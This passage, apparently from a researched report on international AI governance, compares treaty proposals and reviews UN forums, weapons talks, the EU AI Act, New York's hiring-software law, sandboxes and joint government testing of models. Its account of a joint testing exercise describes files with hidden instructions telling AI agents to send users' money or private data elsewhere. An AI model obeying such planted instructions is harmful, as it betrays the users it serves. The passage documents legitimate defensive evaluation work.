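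| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed number of years has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States have set up a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences have improved enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

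The grades are Finke's own judgements, and "medium" seems too high for the absence of incidents. Finke concedes that a quiet period under strict limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them. Somebody who wanted to keep the limits could also stage an incident.

Nobody can yet define "improved enough", so Finke would leave the definition for later. States would adopt a computing limit for five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In the ozone agreements, by contrast, the limits came later.

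A government that wanted the limits gone could refuse to agree to anything, and companies could build data centres ready for the day the limits expired. Finke also assumes a limit on computing power without a ban on research. If developers needed only a third as many operations each year to get the same result, a training run at the limit after five years would match one 243 times as large at the start. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, that is about 2.4 × 10^26, more than most of the 2026 Claude models used. The figure may be lower, given Davidson's point about small runs, or higher if research speeds up.

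The two drafts differ most over withdrawal. Finke would let a state leave on four months' notice after "extraordinary events", such as a non-member suddenly catching up. The fastest construction of a leading data centre took about four months, so the members would have time to respond. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making machines.

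A short notice period makes joining less risky, but it also lets a member keep its chips, leave and start a huge training run soon afterwards. The stricter rule would prevent this only if the other members could enforce it. They could probably enforce it against a small country, but they would have much less chance against the United States, which has pulled out of a missile-defence treaty and twice out of the Paris climate agreement. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI.

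### Replies to the charge of overreach

Scher and colleagues expect critics to say that their proposal gives governments dangerous powers. They agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and say they would keep the ban as narrow as they can. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specialised uses would be exempt. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are crucial, so governments would not have to watch many people. However, they would also ban the design of more efficient AI chips, which would extend the ban well beyond a few AI laboratories. By their count, the main hardware companies employ about a million people, though only a small share of them design chips.

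They answer the objection that their plan would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and keep some research secret. This is a good answer for somebody who thinks superintelligence may come soon, but somebody who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts would see the surveillance as a certain harm accepted to prevent a speculative danger.

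Scher and colleagues say less about the states that would not sit on the council. The United States and China could amend the agreement for all its members by agreeing between themselves. Smaller countries would be giving them a power that the two would surely refuse to give anyone else. Each member has more say under the Montreal Protocol, even when its parties decide by majority vote.

Belfield defends the rules by arguing that only the five to ten largest companies would face them, and that a risk assessment would add little to the cost of a frontier training run. This defence weakens if governments lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, because more developers would then cross it. Belfield also answers three objections to copying the nuclear agency. Critics say that governments disagree about the danger, and Belfield replies that testing models would supply evidence about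 it. They say that software is not a physical thing like uranium, and Belfield replies that training models takes enormous physical plants, though this reply is weaker now than it was in 2024. They also say that the nuclear agency has failed, and Belfield replies that most assessments consider it a success.

Sovereignty is harder to protect by narrowing the rules. Ansari warns that remote off-switches would give a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, power over everyone else's computers, and doubts that importing states would accept this. Requiring several governments to agree before a switch is used might help, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

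### Parts that governments could try first

Governments could try some pieces of each plan without committing themselves to the rest.

| Proposal | Could run alone | Needs other parts | Early sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | Chip register, searches for hidden clusters, trial inspections | A lasting ban at 10^24, which needs chip tracking and research limits | Models trained below the limit keep getting more capable |
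| Belfield | National rules, joint testing of models, chip serial numbers | Refusing chips to uncertified countries, which needs a certifier and united suppliers | Uncertified countries still get chips, or capable models appear below the threshold |
| Finke | An expert body that drafts conditions for relaxing limits | Relaxing limits on those conditions, which needs limits to relax | Members cannot agree on a draft, or companies build for the expiry date |

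A trial search for hidden chips would be especially informative. Suppose a cheat needs 100 small clusters and inspectors have a 5% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the inspectors will find at least one cluster 99.4% of the time. If the chance is 1% for each cluster, they will find at least one 63% of the time. Scattering chips is therefore riskier for the cheat than it first appears. But if a government hid all 100 clusters in military bases, it would defeat every search in the same way, and the chances would no longer be independent. A trial should include clusters that a government agency has tried hard to hide, and report how many the inspectors missed.

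Inspectors could use a single data centre to test their other main skill, telling whether chips are training a model or running ordinary AI services. One team would run ordinary services on some days and secretly train a model on others, disguising the training as well as it could, while a second team tried to tell the days apart. If the second team did poorly, that would show that a treaty would cost more than its supporters had hoped, because many more chips would have to stand idle. It would not prove that a treaty is impossible, since inspectors could still turn chips off.

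Finke's expert body could start work before any limits exist. Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which dangers worry them and which remedies look promising, and expects many contradictory answers at first. If the body had no agreed draft three years into a five-year agreement, governments would know two years in advance that the limits might end before anyone had decided what would make lifting them safe.

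## The record of international AI negotiations and institutions

No government has accepted an international limit on training AI models, and no international body has the right to inspect a data centre. But by December 2026 governments had set up a yearly UN forum and a scientific panel on AI, written a treaty on AI and human rights, and spent years discussing autonomous weapons. The United States and China had also started talks on AI.

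### A forum for every government

The UN General Assembly created two institutions by consensus in August 2025. Governments meet once a year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to compare their approaches, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises research for them. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can make binding rules.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The Dialogue's two chairs put it at 2,200 people from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. By either count, many of the countries that attended have no seat in smaller groups that discuss AI, such as the G7.

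The meeting's main product was an 18-page summary by the chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which they saw views converging: AI could do a lot of good if governments weigh its risks; countries differ greatly in their computing power, data and skills; governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children; and no government or company can govern AI alone. These points place no obligations on AI developers.

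Countries disagreed even on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly asked for AI that respects international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement, and Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights in theirs.

The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027. Its chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also hold talks for governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These understandings would feed into a UN review in September 2027. If the talks succeed, governments will have an agreed list of priorities two years after they created the Dialogue.

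### Why help was easier to agree on than rules

EJIL: Talk! identified access to AI for every country as one recurring theme in the governments' statements that might lead to real commitments. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had also stressed it, telling the opening session that billions of people remained excluded from the technology, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

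Most UN members do not train advanced models, so they would benefit tangibly from computers and training courses but see much less benefit from a limit on American and Chinese companies. Donors can support such help because each decides how much to give and they don't need to trust one another. In the ten-state example, this help resembles case A, where one state's contribution does some good whatever the others do. A rule against dangerous models may resemble case B, where one state's contribution does no good unless enough others join.

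"Capacity" is also vague enough that two governments can both support it while wanting different things, since it can mean a data centre, a university course or a team of inspectors. As Lindblom observed, people often agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose.

The evidence from aid supports some of this help more than the rest. Supplying equipment is the easy part. Peru gave laptops to rural primary schools through the One Laptop per Child programme, and a randomized trial in 318 schools measured the results after 15 months. Computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18. Scores in maths and language did not improve, though pupils did somewhat better on tests of general reasoning. The chairs in Geneva drew a similar distinction when they asked for capacity and "not access alone".

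Building the capacity to regulate is harder still. Pritchett and colleagues found that decades of aid for this purpose had added little to what governments could do, partly because donors rewarded new laws and offices. An AI programme could easily repeat this mistake by paying for a national AI strategy and an agency with nobody qualified to examine a model. It would do better to start with a problem the government already has, such as finding out whether a diagnostic system works on a hospital's own patients. It could also choose the first ministries by lottery, as BRAC chose its first areas in Bangladesh.

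The aid cuts of 2025 also limit the money available. The help on offer is not tied to any limit on AI, whereas the payments that brought China and India into the Montreal Protocol were tied to limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Free access to AI may be worth giving for its own sake, but governments that give it unconditionally will have less to offer later if they want others to join a treaty.

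### The scientific panel

The UN panel has 40 members, who serve unpaid and in a personal capacity for three years, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. They must report every year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. They work from existing research and cannot make companies hand over data.

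The UN's AI panel finished its first report in three months. The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years for each round of reports, which would be far too slow for AI. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the long timetable leaves room for extensive review. The AI panel can also publish short briefs between reports, which get even less review.

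Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Almost everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American ones. The founding resolution did not settle how the panel would adopt its working rules. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report* recommends that the panel publish each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does.

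Publishing these interests would be sensible and take little effort, but the panel can still work with members from industry, as the Montreal Protocol's expert panels did. The more important difference is that governments could respond to those panels' reports by tightening limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas the AI panel reports to a Dialogue that has no power to tighten limits.

The panel may still help a future treaty by persuading governments that doubt the danger, but it would have few resources for doing so. Guterres announced that the UN's technology office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO would supply the panel's staff on loan. Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that UN bodies often compete for the same shrinking donations.

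### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Dialogue leaves out military AI, so governments discuss autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack a target without further human action, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

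The members met in Geneva for a week in November 2026, and a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks the changes to the text. Its tone is partisan because Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but its account of the successive drafts is specific.

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
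| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" that would codify existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

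Russia reportedly rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegates said Moscow had not authorised them to agree to any negotiations. Løvold says the United States also worked to weaken the text. In the end, states promised to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding.

Consensus favours the state most willing to leave without an agreement. Suppose each state has a limit on how strict a text it will accept, from 0 for no text to 10 for a complete ban. If 100 states would accept an 8 and one would accept only a 2, a two-thirds vote could produce an 8, but consensus can produce at most a 2. If the 100 think a 2 is better than no text, they have a reason to accept it. The reluctant state knows this, so it can keep asking for more concessions.

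Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", though she granted that others might view it less favorably. The result keeps Russia and the United States in the talks, but either can still block the accord in 2028, and many supporters of a treaty now want to negotiate elsewhere.

In 1997, after talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, willing states wrote their own treaty banning them. More than 160 states joined, and they have destroyed over 50 million mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving, because they feared a Russian attack. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could also do some good and be stricter than one negotiated under the convention. But it would probably not bind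 the countries with the most advanced weapons, and its members might leave when they felt most threatened.

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

On 19 November, while the talks in Geneva continued, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen at a summit of Pacific economies. Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, though he said that its harmful elements needed careful management, while Xi wanted the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump also told an interviewer that the two had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

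The most concrete result concerned military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying at one point that this covered "any military decisions" and at another that it covered only "major" operations. The difference could be important because a missile-defence system that fires by itself within seconds would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism.

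Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower, clearer promise in November 2024 that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it too lacked any means of verification.

The Shenzhen meeting was the third between Trump and Xi in 2026. After the first, in May, China announced that the two had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The dialogue was due to meet by November. This looks like slow progress towards the first steps in Scher and colleagues' plan, a joint declaration and an exchange of information. But Trump had written before the September meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as quoted in Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The United States also tightened its restrictions on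 selling AI chips to China three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

China has a reason to go a little further. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* argues that Beijing fears American companies will build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese networks exposed. It might therefore support rules on misuse and crisis communication. Beijing also sees AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, as a chance to catch up, so it has much less reason to accept a general slowdown.

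Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. With both sides thinking this way, an incident channel is a realistic goal because neither has to give up any capability to use it. A limit on training would require each to give up what it regards as its protection against the other.

### A binding treaty with wide exemptions

The first binding international treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, the EU and several smaller countries have signed it.

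Parties to the convention must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. They have to assess risks, in certain situations tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, and give people harmed by AI a way to complain. They must also consider whether to ban some uses. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures" of its choice.

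National defence is outside the convention. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. Research and development is also mostly exempt until a system is ready for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. A company could therefore train a very dangerous model without breaking the convention. Parties will report to one another on what they have done, but the convention has no inspectors or penalties.

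The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By the end of 2025 none had ratified it, so it was not in force. Downs and colleagues would probably call the convention undemanding, because many signatories already had laws on privacy and discrimination that covered much of what it requires. Those signatories were still slow to ratify it.

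### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a good test of whether governments can carry out ambitious AI rules they have agreed on. The EU has courts, money and experienced officials, and its law applies directly in 27 countries. Companies that break the strictest rules risk fines of up to 7% of their worldwide sales. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements were to take effect in stages over three years.

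| Step | Original date | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | The first draft reached public consultation in October 2025 |
| National authorities in place | August 2025 | Many governments missed the date |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |

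The delay in the standards also delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose but relies on the standards to explain how to measure and document accuracy. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, the company has to guess how to comply, and an inspector who disagrees has little basis for objecting. The European Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed the postponement in November 2025.

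Politics also contributed to the delay. Many companies had lobbied for one, and the US government had criticised European technology rules. A government losing enthusiasm for a law can cite late standards as a respectable reason to postpone it. So the delays do not prove the original timetable was impossible, although the standards bodies were clearly behind before anyone proposed changing it.

Other parts of the Act started on time. Its bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, applied from August 2025, though the code of practice that explains them came out about two months late. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises these duties, which affect relatively few companies. The high-risk rules require thousands of companies, 27 governments and several committees of engineers to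 be ready at the same time.

The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025 and planned to have 140. Only some of them supervise models, because the office also promotes European AI and funds research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, or roughly 40 for every member of the AI Office. Regulators need fewer people than the companies they supervise, but some of those people must understand the most advanced models, and people who do can earn far more at the companies.

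### What an inspectorate needs

The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, is much larger than any of the new AI bodies.

| Body | People | What it can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA | About 2,500 staff | Nuclear material and sites, under agreements with states |
| EU AI Office | About 125 staff in 2025 | Companies' documents and, when its powers apply, their models |
| UN scientific panel | 40 unpaid members, with staff lent by three UN bodies | Published research |

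The comparison is a little unfair to the UN, because its members did not ask the panel to carry out inspections. Many other UN bodies work on AI, but they do not form a single organisation that could do this.

The IAEA spends roughly €150 million of its annual regular budget of more than €400 million on safeguards at about 1,300 sites, or around €115,000 per site. If inspecting a large data centre cost the same, inspecting 1,000 of them would cost about €115 million a year. By comparison, the 100,000 chips in a single very large data centre would cost about $3 billion at the prices Scher and colleagues used.

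The real cost could be several times higher, because inspectors might have to stay on site and a new agency would lack the IAEA's decades of experience. Governments could still easily afford it. An AI inspectorate would have more trouble recruiting qualified people, developing methods that work against a state determined to cheat, and getting permission to enter than it would getting money. The IAEA took decades to reach its present powers, so requiring an AI agency to verify a worldwide halt in its first year would be a clear case of premature load bearing.

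### Unrealistic plans or missing political will

This record gives sceptics plenty of evidence that comprehensive treaties are unrealistic. After more than a decade of talks in Geneva, governments could not agree to "negotiate" about one kind of weapon. They exempted defence from the human rights convention. Even the EU, which has far more power over its members than any treaty body would have, postponed much of its own law. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that including everyone in the UN forum makes agreement on substance harder. Hoffman and colleagues also found that treaties from smaller forums seemed to do better.

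Supporters of a treaty attribute the same events to a lack of political will. In their view, Russia blocked the weapons text to avoid restrictions and would probably have blocked an easier plan too. The United States voted against even an advisory panel. According to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), Washington and Beijing each see the other as the problem. If political will is the real obstacle, a serious accident could create it quickly.

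History offers some support for the hope that a disaster will push governments to agree. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two nuclear treaties, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping after it. The first took effect a month later. But governments had few remaining objections to what these treaties required. They did not adopt a broader treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. Although COVID-19 killed millions of people, governments negotiated for more than three years before adopting a pandemic agreement in May 2025. They postponed its most disputed part, on sharing dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them.

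A crisis can therefore produce an agreement within months if the remedy is simple and suits nearly everyone. An AI accident might quickly lead to a duty to warn other countries, especially if Washington and Beijing already had a working incident channel. It would be less likely to produce a strict limit on training, unless it convinced both governments that they were safer without the technology than with a lead in it. They might instead blame each other, or decide that the accident showed how dangerous it would be to fall behind.

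Political will and capacity also affect each other. Governments rarely pay for an inspectorate before they want a treaty, and they are reluctant to sign a treaty that nobody can verify. The EU's experience suggests that capacity would remain a problem even if a crisis suddenly created the will, because it takes years to write standards and train inspectors. Treaty supporters who expect such a crisis therefore have good reason to begin that work beforehand. Supporters of incremental experimental governance also recommend much of this work, such as registers of data centres and trial inspections.

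## What has been tested in AI governance

Governments have adopted many limited measures on AI, but step-by-step experimentation also requires somebody to evaluate those measures and change them if they don't work. Academics and state auditors have carried out several unusually detailed evaluations of New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, since it took effect in July 2023. None of them could establish whether the law had reduced discrimination.

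### A hiring law with no denominator

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. Employers that rely heavily on such software must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary, and tell applicants that they use it. The auditor calculates impact ratios. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass a screening, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 does not forbid such a ratio.

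In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for employers' audit reports and notices to applicants as if they were applying for jobs. In late 2023 the students checked 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Local Law 144 applies only if the software's output counts for more than any other factor or overrules human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether it does. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. When an audit is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the employer has no such software, has exempted itself or is ignoring the law, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". One employer said it had chosen not to use its software for New York jobs, an effect of the law that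 a count of published audits would not show.

The published audits were favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But several auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Unfavourable audits may therefore be missing from the public record, like the nudge trials that found no effect.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. These covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, which often includes automated screening. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass the screening, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.9. If another 40 applicants who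 did not state their sex all fail, and all of them are women, the true ratio is 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

The New York State Comptroller tested New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, so a lack of complaints didn't show that employers were obeying the law. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so the evaluation may improve enforcement.

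The city could have learned much more with some preparation. It passed the law in late 2021, which left more than a year to collect data before the rules took effect. It could have required every large employer to declare whether it used screening software, so that researchers would know how many audits to expect. It could then have started the audit requirement at half of those employers, chosen by lottery, and compared who got interviews. Instead, the law took effect for everyone on the same day. The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages, but each duty starts on the same date in all 27 countries, so the stages do not create a comparison group either.

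### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets selected companies try a new product on a limited scale while a regulator supervises. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea to a British chief scientific adviser who modelled it on clinical trials. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox for financial companies in 2016, and more than 50 countries have since copied it. These countries generally left out random assignment, the feature that makes a clinical trial informative.

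The best evidence comes from the original British sandbox. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied the 118 companies that the FCA accepted, out of 375 applicants, in five groups between 2016 and 2019. It compared companies already in the sandbox with those that would enter later, and found that entry raised the capital a company obtained over the next two years by about 15%, or $700,000. It also found that 75% of sandbox companies were still in business, compared with 60% of similar companies that never entered.

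The result on capital is more convincing than the one on survival because it compares only companies that had passed the FCA's selection. The gap in survival may partly reflect the FCA's skill at picking good companies. The comparison on capital is still imperfect, since the FCA did not randomize the order of entry and some companies may have delayed raising money until they entered.

For AI safety, the outcome measured matters more than these flaws. Attracting investment was one of the sandbox's aims, so Cornelli and colleagues' test was fair, but they considered it too early to measure effects on consumers. A sandbox for medical AI could help companies raise money while doing nothing to stop a dangerous product from reaching patients.

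Ahern found little other research on whether sandboxes work. Regulators reported mixed effects on competition, and supervising a few companies closely takes a lot of staff time. The AI Act nevertheless requires every EU member state to provide an AI sandbox. Participants must still obey the whole Act and are not presumed to comply with it when they finish, so companies may see little reason to apply. If national regulators interpret the Act differently, companies may choose the most lenient regulator.

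Regulators have continued to expand these schemes. The FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that 37% of applications involved AI, up from 31% in 2025. Britain's medicines regulator finished the 13-month second phase of its own AI sandbox in May, according to GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026). These reports show that companies and regulators are interested, but they don't show that products have become safer.

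*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) describes software for running technical tests in the EU's sandboxes. In an early pilot, the one AI system it assessed visibly improved, but this is weak evidence because there was no comparison. The paper still makes a good case that sandboxes should record their results in a form that other regulators can compare and reuse. EU governments may be moving in this direction. On 4 December 2026 they agreed on common principles for sandboxes of all kinds. These include rules for assessing the sandboxes' impact, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

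### Governments testing models together

The most international experiments so far have been on methods for testing AI models. A network of government institutes that evaluate AI, whose ten members include Britain, the United States, Kenya and the EU, has published three joint exercises. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, in which Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of private information and Britain led tests on hacking.

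Singapore's part used 158 tasks, which the institutes translated from English into eight other languages. Two AI models attempted them as agents, using simulated tools that could not affect anything outside the test. In some tasks, the agent had to read a file for an honest user, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to someone else. The agent passed if it ignored the instruction. It failed if it obeyed the instruction or if it refused the user's legitimate request, because an agent that refuses everything would be safe but useless.

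Two other AI models graded the agents, and people then graded them too. The institutes measured the discrepancy rate, which is the share of attempts on which the AI graders and the people disagreed. This rate is useful because people cannot read millions of results and would have to rely on AI graders. However, the human graders could see the AI graders' verdicts, which may have influenced them and made the AI graders look more reliable than they were.

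Seah and colleagues say their main purpose was to learn how to test agents, not to rank models. The institutes learned between rounds. The previous exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), used only one AI grader. For the third exercise, the institutes added a second AI grader and asked people to record more about the quality of each answer. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). These are step-by-step experiments, but they test methods of measurement rather than rules, so they do not show whether government testing of models makes companies behave more safely.

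*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from grading answers to writing ten fraud tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. Under a treaty, a government that writes questions but cannot run the test would have to trust another country's results, and could not repeat the test if it suspected a mistake. In a future exercise, two institutes could run the same test separately and compare their verdicts.

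### The White House Accord

The American government has also moved in small steps, but it has done less to make sure it learns from them. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. If the tests and their consequences stay secret, nobody outside government can judge whether the tests have made any model safer.

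On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

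These deadlines specify what companies must set up, but not what must improve. A company could hire an auditor on time and remain as unsafe as before, an example of what Pritchett and colleagues call isomorphic mimicry. The auditors will also arrive a month before there is a standard to audit against. They could usefully spend January recording how each company's controls work before the standards apply, because without that record nobody will be able to tell later what changed.

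| Question about the Accord | Data needed |
| --- | --- |
| Can the auditors find weaknesses? | All their findings, and how many deliberately planted faults they caught |
| Do companies fix what they find? | The date of each finding and of a successful retest |
| Does dangerous behaviour become rarer? | Serious incidents per million tasks, under one definition, before and after |
| Did the Accord cause the change? | The same figures for similar parts of a company where audits started later |

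A simple count of incidents would be misleading. If a company's agents cause 10 serious incidents in 100 million tasks one year and 20 in 400 million the next, the count doubles even though the rate halves. Better monitoring could also raise the count by revealing incidents that used to go unnoticed. The auditors would therefore need to search a random sample of each company's records in the same way every year.

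The six companies all have the same deadline, so they cannot serve as comparisons for one another. But each has many internal teams and products that use AI. If the auditors cannot examine them all at once, they could use a lottery to decide which start first, as BRAC did in Bangladesh. This would show whether audits improve a team's controls, but not whether the Accord slows a race between companies.

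The auditors' independence matters as much as the data. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about both the science of outside evaluation and the independence of the evaluators. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up a related worry, that auditors may gain access without learning anything useful.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), development economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a trial on this problem with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Many auditors reported that a plant's pollution was just within the legal limit when it was actually well above. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck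 some of their measurements. These auditors became more honest, and the plants then polluted less.

An AI company has far more money and political influence than a dye factory in Gujarat, and a model's safety is harder to measure than smoke. But auditors face similar incentives if the companies they audit choose and pay them. The Gujarat trial is a good reason for the Accord to pool the fees and have a third party assign the auditors.

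### How much evidence is enough

Many researchers want AI policy to rest on evidence, but they disagree about what governments should do while that evidence is missing. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that policy should produce evidence as well as use it. Governments could encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm afterwards, and protect independent researchers from legal threats. The results would inform stronger rules. Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, also co-wrote this paper.

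Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof can become an excuse for doing nothing. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence partly to put off regulation. A strict standard also favours action on easily documented harms over new or hard-to-measure ones. AI companies control much of the relevant information, so they could benefit from evidence gaps they helped create.

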